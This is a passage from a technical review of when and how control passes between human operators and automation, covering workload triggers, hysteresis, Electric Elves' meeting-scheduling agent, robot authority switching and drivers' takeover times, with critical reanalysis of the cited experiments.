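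Bailey and colleagues also found that people who pressed the bar more often tracked the target less accurately. The researchers attributed this to distraction, but it is equally possible that people who were tracking badly asked for more help.

The experiments support EEG triggers less strongly than the comparison suggests. Participants with the EEG trigger did not perform significantly better than the group who received somebody else's switches, and their workload was not significantly lower. The one clear benefit was that people inclined to trust automation too much remembered the instruments' readings better. The EEG group's advantage over the space-bar group may therefore have come mostly from not having to choose when to switch, and any reasonable schedule might have provided that.

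### Measuring the operator

Bodily signals are attractive as triggers because a supervisor may think hard for several minutes without touching anything, which leaves no performance to measure. Filling in a questionnaire during the task would interrupt the work. *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a program for classifying EEG recordings, points out that people complete the standard workload questionnaire only after the task, when it is too late to trigger a change of control.

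The signals have their own delay, though. Bailey and colleagues used the ratio of fast brain waves, which tend to accompany engagement, to slower ones. They averaged it over the previous 20 seconds and updated it every two. If a person's load suddenly jumps, this average takes ten seconds to move halfway to its new value, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly 280 metres in that time. A shorter average would respond faster but also react to more of the signal's random variation.

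Readings are also hard to interpret. A reaction time of a fifth of a second is fast for almost anyone, but a brain response of 15 microvolts means little without details of the recording, so the 1992 proposal assumed that each pilot would have a personal profile. Progress has been slower than Feigh and colleagues suggested in 2012, when they thought better sensors were bringing such triggers close to practical use. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a study of how cars ask drivers to take over, describes such workload measures as extremely hard to replicate and heavily dependent on interpretation.

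Performance is easier to interpret, but people can keep it up for a while by trying harder. A pilot may fly very well under a heavy workload by neglecting smaller tasks, then fly worse when the workload lasts too long or increases slightly. A trigger based only on poor flying will therefore activate late.

*Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) found this kind of hidden strain in people who worked in physical contact with a robot under 18 combinations of temperature, noise and light. Their performance stayed steady, while bodily signs of strain rose with the temperature. These signs might have activated a trigger that a measure of performance would not have, but they could have done so for the wrong reason, because heat affects the heart and skin whether or not a person is thinking hard.

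A good measure also has to identify which kind of load is too high. A pilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still have no trouble listening to the radio. If the software detects only that the pilot is overloaded, it may take over the radio and leave the pilot with just as much to look at.

Models of workload can, in principle, deal with this. According to an influential theory by Wickens, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources, so reading a map while watching a display is harder than reading it while listening. Software with such a model could add up the demands of the current tasks and step in when two visual ones coincide. But it would treat everybody alike, so a very good pilot would get help at the same point as an average one.

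The right workload threshold is hard to set in advance. Hussein and colleagues describe experiments by Rusnock and others in which the best threshold depended on both the person and the task. Raising the threshold, so that help came later, always increased workload but made people more aware of what was going on only in some tasks.

Some designers now try to detect emotion as well. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people operated two robot arms with no assistance, with ordinary assistance, or with assistance that adapted to their emotional state. On the first task, people were less frustrated with adaptive assistance than with ordinary assistance. But those with no assistance reported the least mental effort, 4.3 compared with 5.9 for ordinary assistance and 6.2 for adaptive assistance. Some of the extra effort may have come from learning what the arms would do, since the adaptive assistance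 seemed slightly unpredictable at first.

### False triggers, missed triggers and combinations

A trigger can fail by transferring control unnecessarily (a false trigger) or by not transferring it when it should (a missed trigger). Changing the threshold usually makes one error less common and the other more common.

Combining triggers has a similar effect. Suppose a camera and a workload monitor each miss 20% of the occasions when a robot should hand over control, and each trigger falsely on 10% of the occasions when it should not. If their errors are independent, combining them gives these results:

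| Rule | Missed triggers | False triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either one alone | 20% | 10% |
| Hand over only if both agree | 36% | 1% |
| Hand over if either one fires | 4% | 19% |

The choice between the last two rows depends on which error does more harm. The errors are often not independent. For example, smoke can obscure the camera's view and alarm the operator at the same time.

Combining signals helps most when each measures something different. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) gave an exploring robot a rule that combined two signals and was learned from records of earlier missions. One signal estimated whether the robot could make progress on its own, and the other estimated how much progress had followed when a person stepped in. The robot alerted its operator when it was stuck and help was likely to be useful. With only the first signal, it would also have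 called people to problems they could not solve. In simulated and physical trials, the rule improved performance and reduced the operators' workload.

### Supervising several uncrewed vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested a performance trigger. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from an uncrewed aircraft, helped a ground vehicle get around obstacles, and answered radio messages, some of which were questions about the situation. They also had to press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved.

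The trigger was based on that last task. People often fail to notice a change on a crowded display, particularly if something else flashes at the same moment. In an earlier trial of the same simulation without automation, operators noticed 35% of the changes, but only 13% when the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing.

The experiment compared three arrangements. In the manual missions, operators did everything themselves. In the fixed missions, software took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the computer counted how many of the first four changes the operator had noticed, and turned on the same software halfway through only if the operator had noticed fewer than half. The first two rows of results cover the second half of the missions.

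| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly did better than manual work. The adaptive kind also did better than the fixed kind on map changes and workload, but the difference on the questions was not statistically significant. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the adaptive kind's advantage to its trigger, which gave help to the people who needed it.

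A problem with that explanation is that nearly every operator received the same help at the same time under both arrangements. In the busier adaptive missions, every operator fell below the threshold, so the aid always came on. In the easier ones, it stayed off only four times. The aid therefore came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed missions, and in both it then stayed on to the end.

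The four exceptions cannot account for the 15-point gap, because even if those operators had noticed every change, the average would have risen by less than four percentage points. The paper also reports the same statistical results with those participants left out. Something other than the timing of the aid must have caused the gap, and the experiment does not show what it was. The experiment is good evidence that automatic target identification helps a busy operator, but it gives only weak support for the trigger.

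Four map changes are also a small sample for judging an operator. If each change is noticed or missed independently, an operator who notices 60% of changes in the long run would score below 50% about 18% of the time and get help they didn't need. One who notices only 30% would score at least 50% about 35% of the time and get no help. Counting more changes would reduce both errors but delay help.

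### Starting, sustaining and ending a change

The signal that starts a change of control may differ from the one that sustains or ends it. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, poor performance turned on the automation, which then stayed on until the mission ended. In the space-bar experiment, a request turned it on and a timer turned it off after ten seconds. Bailey and colleagues later wondered whether ten seconds was too short, and whether the participants should have chosen the length.

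The end of automatic control needs particular care because an aircraft must be under control at every moment. An autopilot that switches on unexpectedly may work against the pilot, but both are still flying the aircraft. If it switches off unexpectedly, the pilot may think it is still on, leaving nobody flying. Something similar happened on Asiana flight 214, when the automatic throttle stopped controlling airspeed without the crew noticing. An autopilot may also switch off because conditions have exceeded its limits, so the pilot has to take over when the aircraft is hardest to fly.

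Good automation can make unexpected events harder to handle. The 1992 report describes a helicopter simulation in which automatic altitude control improved the pilots' performance and kept their workload low, but made them significantly slower to respond to unexpected events while hovering.

One safeguard is to require agreement before control moves. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) sets out a rule that lets a person take control from the machine by overriding it, but lets the machine take control from a person only if both agree. This protects the person from losing control without warning. The rule does not help when an autopilot can no longer fly, because it cannot wait for consent.

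*AutoIntervene* (2026) tested robots that learn tasks by imitating people, and scored the handover to the operator separately from the return to the robot. It measured how often control went to the operator after a failure, how often it returned properly once the operator had fixed the problem, and how many normal runs the software interrupted needlessly. The last measure counts each interrupted run once, however many times control changes hands, so it does not show repeated switching.

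The trigger compared the robot's camera view and proposed movement with those recorded in successful runs. Without the movement check, control still went to the operator in at least 90% of failures, but it returned properly to the robot in only 56% of cases. The view could look normal again before the robot had a sensible movement to make.

### Why control flips back and forth

If the same threshold starts and ends a change of control, control keeps switching back and forth whenever the measurement fluctuates around it. Similarly, a thermostat that turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would keep switching it on and off in response to tiny changes in temperature.

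Engineers therefore leave a gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation, gives the example of an air damper that opens fully when carbon dioxide rises above 900 parts per million. With a gap of 100, it does not begin to close until the level has fallen to 800. A wider gap reduces switching and wear, but it also lets conditions drift further before the system responds.

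Workload triggers also need a gap between the thresholds for starting and ending help because the help itself changes the workload. Suppose an operator's workload is 70 without an aid and 50 with it, and there is a single threshold of 60. The aid comes on, the workload falls to 50, and the aid goes off. The workload then returns to 70 and the aid comes on again, although the job has not changed. To prevent this, the threshold for ending the help has to be more than 20 points below the one for starting it, because the aid lowers the workload by 20 points. The uncrewed-vehicle experiment avoided the problem only because its aid never went off.

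The gap also guarantees a minimum time between switches. If the thresholds are h points apart and the measurement cannot change faster than r points a second, at least h/r seconds must pass before control can change again. With a gap of 25 points and a maximum rate of 5 points a second, that is five seconds. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a more general result that allows the width of the gap to vary with the situation. *Set-based and Dynamical Feedback-augmented Hands-off Control* (2025) found that some distance between the switching boundaries helped prevent rapid oscillation in a simulation of a driver-assistance controller.

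An interval of five seconds may be mathematically sound but useless to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that rapid cycling between manual and automatic control could harm performance, because people need time after each switch to work out again how to manage several tasks at once. The idea was still being tested, and they listed how to regulate these cycles among the open design questions.

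Robots in recent experiments still switch control back and forth. One of the methods that *AutoIntervene* used for comparison had a single threshold for how unfamiliar a situation was, so a slight rise in that score could send control straight back to the operator soon after the operator had returned it. Another method had the opposite fault of leaving control with the operator. It measured how far the operator's actions differed from those the robot would have chosen, and they kept differing while the operator fixed the problem.

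A designer can also discourage frequent switching by penalizing each switch. In a simulation of a car keeping to its lane, *Flip-Team* (2026) penalized a human takeover more than a return to automatic control, because a person has to redirect their attention. Compared with leaving the automatic controller in charge throughout, switching cut the worst-case cost by 18.65%. Leaving the human controller in charge throughout cut it by 17.64%, so nearly all of the gain was available without switching.

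## How a machine decides whether to ask a person

A trigger marks a change in conditions, but the software still has to decide whether the change is worth a person's attention. The rover in the sand could wake its operator or first try to back out by itself. She would probably make a better decision than the rover, but the interruption takes up her time, and she might not answer.

### Simple rules for asking

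*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the rules for handing over control that researchers had tried by the end of the 1990s. Gunderson and Martin had robots hand over control whenever uncertainty was high. Dorais and colleagues favoured a handover when a wrong decision could do serious harm. Horvitz and colleagues had their software calculate whether the expected benefit of a better decision outweighed the disruption of interrupting someone.

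Suppose a calendar program like the one Horvitz built detects that its user may want an appointment entered. Using invented numbers, let a wanted entry be worth 10, an unwanted one −10, and doing nothing 0. Asking her first subtracts 3 because it interrupts her. If p is the probability that she wants the entry, entering it without asking is worth 20p − 10 on average, and asking is worth 10p − 3. The program should therefore do nothing if p is below 30%, ask if p is between 30% and 70%, and enter the appointment if p is higher. If an unwanted entry were worth −100 instead, the program should ask whenever p is between 30% and 97%.

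The expected-value rule therefore already allows for both uncertainty and harm. But it assumes that the user answers promptly, which was reasonable for a program whose user was sitting at the screen.

### Electric Elves

Electric Elves was an office assistant that Scerri and colleagues ran for their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a program called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. A handheld computer with a GPS receiver helped Friday estimate where its user was.

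Friday's most frequent and difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. She usually knew better than the software, but her colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room while it waited for her reply.

The first version learned from its user's past choices. One set of learned rules predicted what she would do, and another predicted whether she would want to make the decision herself. If the rules called for asking her, Friday waited indefinitely, and her colleagues wasted their time. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted by itself if it had no reply after five minutes. This helped, but round-the-clock use still produced some dramatic failures:

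- Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, without regard for the other people attending.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a timeout.

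The time limit was a poor fix because it returned the decision to software that had learned to leave it to a person. It also did not account for how long people took to answer. Users replied in about five minutes on average at their desks and in about an hour on the handheld. If replies arrive at random at a steady rate, 63% of desk replies would come within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld replies would. Friday would therefore nearly always make the decision itself when the user was out of the office.

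### Asking with a time limit

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends when the person or the software makes the decision. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the software agent, and a number in brackets sets a time limit. H(5)A means that the software asks the person and decides by itself if it gets no reply within five minutes. D stands for an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting. In HDA, the software asks, postpones the meeting if it gets no reply, and decides by itself if there is still no reply.

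The failed version of Friday had used H(5)A for every question. The new approach chooses a sequence and its time limits to suit each decision, by calculating which has the highest expected utility, or average value over everything that might happen. For asking a person with a time limit T, the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)]

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the case where none does. The symbols mean the following:

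- Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, allowing for the harm that wrong ones do. They can change over time, but here they stay constant.
- p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by the time limit.
- W(t) is the total cost of leaving the decision unmade until time t, such as the time that colleagues waste in the meeting room.

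Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and the software's is worth 6. Replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average wait is five minutes. Waiting t minutes reduces the decision's value by 0.1t².

For each extra minute of waiting, the expected gain is the reply rate times the improvement in the decision, which is 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8. After t minutes, the loss from waiting grows by 0.2t a minute, which exceeds the gain once t passes four. The best time limit is therefore four minutes.

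| Strategy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| A (act at once) | 6.00 |
| H(2)A | 7.01 |
| H(4)A | 7.25 |
| H(10)A | 6.49 |
| H (wait indefinitely) | 5.00 |

Setting the limit two minutes too short or too long makes little difference here, but misjudging how quickly the person replies matters more. If she took 20 minutes on average, H(4)A would be worth only about 5.3, which is less than acting at once, and the best limit would be one minute.

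With a steady reply rate and constant decision quality, a time limit makes sense only if the penalty for each minute of waiting rises. If the penalty stayed at 0.5 a minute, the expected gain of 0.8 would always exceed it, and the software should wait as long as the reply took. If it stayed at 1 a minute, the software should not ask at all.

### Buying time

Suppose the software can postpone the meeting after four minutes without a reply. Postponing subtracts 0.5 from the value of the plan, but further waiting then does only as much harm as it did at the start. If the software asks the person, waits four minutes, postpones the meeting, and waits four more minutes for a reply before acting, the plan is worth about 7.6, compared with 7.25 without the postponement.

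But if those four minutes also pass without a reply, the software's choice is the same as before, so it should postpone again, and so on without end. A rule that looks sensible each time can therefore delay a meeting 50 times. The postponements stop only if each one does more harm than the last, as it would if colleagues were growing more annoyed.

Postponing helps most when the person is neither very quick nor very slow to reply. A quick person will probably answer anyway, and a slow one may not answer even with the extra time. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of postponements is best for every problem.

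They then generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of these, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. If waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and wait. If waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best for the software to give that party a brief chance to respond and then decide itself.

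All these calculations treat each decision separately, but a person with many questions to answer will take longer to answer each one. If three machines in the worked example ask the same person questions and each gets a third of her replies, the reply rate for each question falls to about 0.07 a minute, and the best time limit drops from four minutes to 80 seconds. Scerri and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left it for later work.

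### Planning around a person who moves

The worked example has one steady reply rate, but Friday's user moved between her desk, the meeting room and places outside the department. So Scerri and colleagues put the same quantities into a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and rewards of each action's outcomes. An algorithm then finds the best action for every state, taking into account what may happen later.

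The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states, each combining details such as the user's location, the time until the meeting and whether she had replied. In one plan it produced, Friday asks the user, waits if she does not answer, and then sometimes postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

The estimated values varied widely with the user's location and the kind of meeting. When the user was in her office and the meeting was small, acting alone was worth 14.8, asking with a time limit was worth 41.9, and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. When she was away from the department and the meeting was a large one at which she was only a listener, asking with a time limit was worth no more than acting alone.

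Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually delayed at least half of those without being told to. None of the four serious failures recurred. The mistakes it did make were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the users included the system's designers, who had no objective measure of how good its decisions were. Planning also does not fully explain the results. The designers gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which would have prevented a fiftieth whatever method Friday used to choose its actions.

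Some people also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday classed them as late and delayed the meeting. Some disliked having their location posted on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy and office social norms among its main lessons.

Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalties in the model and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. Friday asked in the most states when the penalty for postponing a meeting was moderate. When the penalty was small, Friday could postpone without much risk, and when it was very large, Friday could safely rule out postponing, so the user's knowledge would have added little in either case.

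Small changes to the costs the researchers had chosen made little difference to Friday's behaviour. But elsewhere in the range, particularly for the value of holding the meeting without the user, small changes altered the plans sharply. A designer who applies this method elsewhere would need to check that the estimates do not fall where the plans are this sensitive.

Some decisions did not need the full model. Three lines of code could replace it for choosing who would present at research meetings, because conditions varied so little. The code asked the group's leader and then acted after a set time. On records of three past choices, it closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the full model.

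### Rules that users could impose

Once Electric Elves was in daily use, people wanted to overrule some of its calculations. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the meeting's start time, because they knew they would always answer then.

Scerri and colleagues expressed these demands as constraints that forbade or required particular actions or states. The algorithm satisfied the prohibitions first, then the requirements, and chose among the remaining plans by expected utility. A user therefore did not have to work out how large a penalty would keep her lunch hour free.

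The algorithm also ruled out any action that could lead to a state from which Friday could not avoid breaking a rule. With ten constraints from various users, it eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model and found a plan in 28% less time, because it had fewer options to compare.

Scerri and colleagues proved that Friday would obey every prohibition if the algorithm found a plan that satisfied them all. The proof assumes that the model includes everything that can happen. If the designers gave an event zero probability and it happened anyway, Friday could end up in a forbidden state.

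A person may not reply even when the software is required to ask. A user who forbids Friday to act alone rules out the final A in H(5)A, so the software may have nothing useful left to do if she is asleep.

### A switch that both sides can operate

Friday could ask its user a single question and wait for the answer. Steering a robot requires constant small decisions, so the software must instead judge whether whoever is driving should continue.

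*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a robot that either drives itself to a destination or follows the operator's joypad. Both the operator and the software can switch between the two modes.

The software judges the driving against an ideal. A route planner has a map without unexpected obstacles or sensor errors, and continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. The switch subtracts the robot's actual speed and smooths the difference over time:

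Eₜ = 0.06eₜ + 0.94Eₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the latest shortfall in speed and Eₜ is the smoothed value. In the first design, control switched when Eₜ passed 0.07 metres a second. If the robot stopped suddenly and eₜ jumped from zero to its maximum of 0.1, it would take 20 readings in a row to trigger the switch.

Chiou and colleagues chose these numbers by replaying earlier trials and looking for the settings that best matched when operators had changed modes. Even so, in a small pilot test the switch changed control far too often to be usable.

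Fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to several categories, such as "medium" and "large", replaced the single threshold. The new rule switched control if the shortfall was large, unless the robot was reversing. A reversing robot makes no progress towards its destination, but whoever is driving may be getting it out of a corner.

When one party does badly, the switch gives control to the other. Unlike Friday, it does not compare the two, and the design assumes that the other party can do better and is willing to take over.

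### Testing the switch

Chiou and colleagues first tested it with 16 people driving a simulated robot. In one part of the course, artificial sensor noise disrupted the robot's own driving. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was moving.

| Who could change control | Time to finish | Workload rating, out of 100 | Changes of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
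| Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |

People finished fastest when either the operator or the software could switch control. But the operator-only results came from an experiment with the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When both could switch control, the software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes on average, and none for four participants. It may still have helped as a backup. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "at least" do "something meaningful".

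The second experiment used a real robot and rotated the order of the arrangements, which dealt with the practice problem. Twelve people searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented disaster victims. They took 366 seconds on average by joypad alone, 328 seconds when they could change control themselves, and 350 seconds when the software could change it too. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant, so the software's intervention brought no clear benefit.

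Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, although the planner's destination was the middle of the room. The software treated this as poor driving and took over, and the operator took control back. Control changed hands 15 times on average when both the software and the operator could change it, compared with nine when only the operator could. The software started about three of the 15 changes, and the operators made the rest. The software already waited a couple of seconds after each change before it could make another, but reading a sign takes longer.

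People also took longer to finish when the software intervened more often. The interventions may have slowed them down, but it is equally possible that the software intervened more for people who were already struggling.

The switch needed to detect that the operator's goal had changed. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting her intentions or letting her and the robot negotiate before control is transferred. An operator could also state a new goal. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that dismantle car batteries from written instructions. A language model turns the instructions into a plan, and the operator can change the plan or take control at any time. This works well if the operator has time to write, but someone steering a robot through a narrow doorway does not.

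### Allowing for reluctance to override

A machine may also need to allow for the chance that a person who ought to step in will not do so. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, published in August 2026, includes this chance in a calculation of when control should move. It uses four quantities:

- g is how much more it would cost, from now on, to leave the machine in control than to have the person in control.
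- h is the cost to the person of switching, including the mental effort.
- a is the cost to the machine of switching.
- p is the probability that the person overrides the machine when it has not offered control.

An override carries a penalty of h and moves control with probability p, so it is worthwhile if pg is at least h. An agreed handover always moves control, but its penalty is h + a. The paper's test used h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. If these are plain numbers and p is 0.7, the machine should keep control while g is below 0.43. The person should override when g is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handover when it is above 0.67.

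Overriding can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. The paper suggests alerting an operator whose tendency to override falls below this threshold, or making it easier for her to step in.

The conditions give the wrong result for people who rarely override. With p at 0.3, the machine hands over control under the published formula once g passes 0.29. But a handover loses 0.5, so at a g of 0.4 it would lose more than it saved. *Flip-Team*, the companion paper, compares an agreed handover with an override in its proof, but never with leaving the machine in control. Adding that comparison would fix the error, and handovers would then begin at a g of 0.5.

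The meaning of p is also unsettled. *Flip-Team* uses the same formula but defines p as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which depends on factors such as delays in the controls. That definition fits the mathematics better, because the formula includes the person's full switching cost even if control does not move. This makes sense if the person tried to switch and failed, but not if they never tried.

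The test simulated a small drone descending to a set height. No people took part, and the "human" was a second automatic controller that corrected errors faster but carried a higher penalty. The researchers chose the values of p themselves.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Changes of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| "Human" throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Change when the error passes a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |
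| New switching conditions | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Cost was 6% lower under the new conditions than with the "human" in control throughout, and 11% lower than with the machine in control throughout. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which do not match these results. It also suggests that the simple threshold did badly because of unnecessary changes of control, but the threshold produced only half as many changes as the new conditions, so poor timing is a likelier cause.

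The whole descent lasted three seconds. A real operator could hardly take in the situation and exchange control nearly twice in that time, so the test checks the mathematics more than whether the method would work with people.

### What each design has to know

All three designs need information that somebody has to supply or estimate in advance.

| Design | What it must know |
| --- | --- |
| Transfer-of-control strategies | How good each party's decisions are, how quickly people reply, and how the costs of waiting and postponing grow |
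| Mixed-initiative switch | A map, the robot's destination, and how fast it ought to be moving |
| 2026 switching conditions | Future costs under each controller, the costs of switching, and the probability of an override |

Reply times are probably the easiest of these to measure, since software can record them during ordinary use. The August 2026 paper proposes measuring the tendency to override by counting how often a person steps in while the machine is in control and has not offered to hand over. This count seems just as easy to record but is harder to interpret, because someone who never steps in may be asleep and need an alert, or may have been watching a machine that did nothing wrong.

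The calculations also assume that the person and the machine have the same goal, but the operators in the search experiment who drove off to read a sign had a different one. *Flip Co-op* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 work, allows their goals to differ partly. The designer would still have to express the difference in numbers, and those operators did not know they would want a closer look until they saw the sign.

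The quality of the person's decisions is harder to estimate, and all three designs use optimistic assumptions about it. Friday's model assumed that any reply from the user was correct. The mixed-initiative switch assumes that the operator can correct anything the robot does badly. The 2026 conditions apply a penalty when a person takes control, but then treat her as fully competent from the start.

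## How well people take over

A person who takes control from a machine usually performs worst in the first few seconds. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a book. It approaches roadworks that its software cannot handle and sounds a chime. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, and work out what is wrong and what the cars around her are doing. She also has to decide whether to brake or change lanes, and get her hands back on the wheel and a foot on a pedal. Even after she acts, it may take some time before she drives as well as if she had been driving all along.

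These stages overlap, and the driver may be holding the wheel before she understands what is happening. Published takeover times therefore depend heavily on which moment the researchers chose to measure.

Most of the measurements come from cars, which have their own scale of automation. The engineering body SAE International sets it. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

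### What watching does to a person

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a reliable machine makes its operator worse at taking over. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching for failures and taking over when one happens. People are poor at watching for something that rarely occurs, and they lose manual skills they don't use. The machine also tends to fail in abnormal conditions, so the operator needs more skill than usual to take over, despite having had little practice.

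Because she has only been watching, she also has to work out from scratch what the process has been doing and what it is likely to do next, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for the plant. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, might require the most operator training.

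Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this argument. Participants made navigation decisions either alone or with an expert system, a program that recommends choices based on stored rules. Depending on the group, the program only made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or did everything itself. Then the program failed, and the participants who had used it had to decide alone.

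People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked manually. They could still report the basic facts of the situation but were worse at understanding what those facts meant. This loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. The task involved choosing rather than steering, so the experiment provides little evidence about the loss of manual skill, which happens much more slowly.

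### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the event that called for a takeover, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

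Much of that range comes from how urgent the experimenters made the situation. In one experiment, people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used about a third of it.

Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, which is the time between the request and the point at which the car can no longer cope. In an earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, Eriksson and Stanton gave average takeover times for the four most common time budgets.

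| Time budget | Average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

A driver who responds in 1.14 seconds when she has three may be rushing, so her response time is poor evidence that three seconds is enough. Likewise, a driver who takes 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown may have seen no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

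Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency handovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Their 26 drivers sat in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car, and received requests to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, during which the car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

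In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned against using emergency tests to decide how much notice drivers should get before a routine handover. With only seven seconds' notice, for example, drivers might swerve or brake harshly when they did not need to. Stanton wanted designers to accommodate the full range of drivers' response times rather than the average.

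The slow responses matter most for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a talk on the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out that its figures were averages, so some individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but the distribution has a long tail of slow ones.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over if they were young and 4.33 seconds if they were old, with standard deviations of about 1.8 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed curve, a rough calculation suggests that about 5% of the young drivers and 8% of the old ones would need more than seven seconds, a time budget often used in experiments.

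These results come almost entirely from simulators, since only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. But the people in those cars were test drivers whose job was to be ready, so their times may not apply to a customer who is reading a book.

### From touching the wheel to driving well

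The final version of the review (Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "takeover time". One ends when the driver is physically ready, for example with her hands on the wheel. The other ends with her first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Drivers become physically ready in about the same time in different situations, probably because the response is largely a reflex, so this time is a poor measure of whether they have understood the problem.

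Drivers may respond badly even when their input is deliberate. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) mention drivers in an earlier study who pressed the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. They used records from two simulator experiments set on city roads to measure how long drivers took to settle down after a takeover. Steering and speed settled in eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and sweating took longer.

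Other measures give much longer times. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road for a certain time. Drivers steered more steadily when the change was predictable. But in both cases, as Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* also reports, they needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their position in the lane, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels more than a kilometre.

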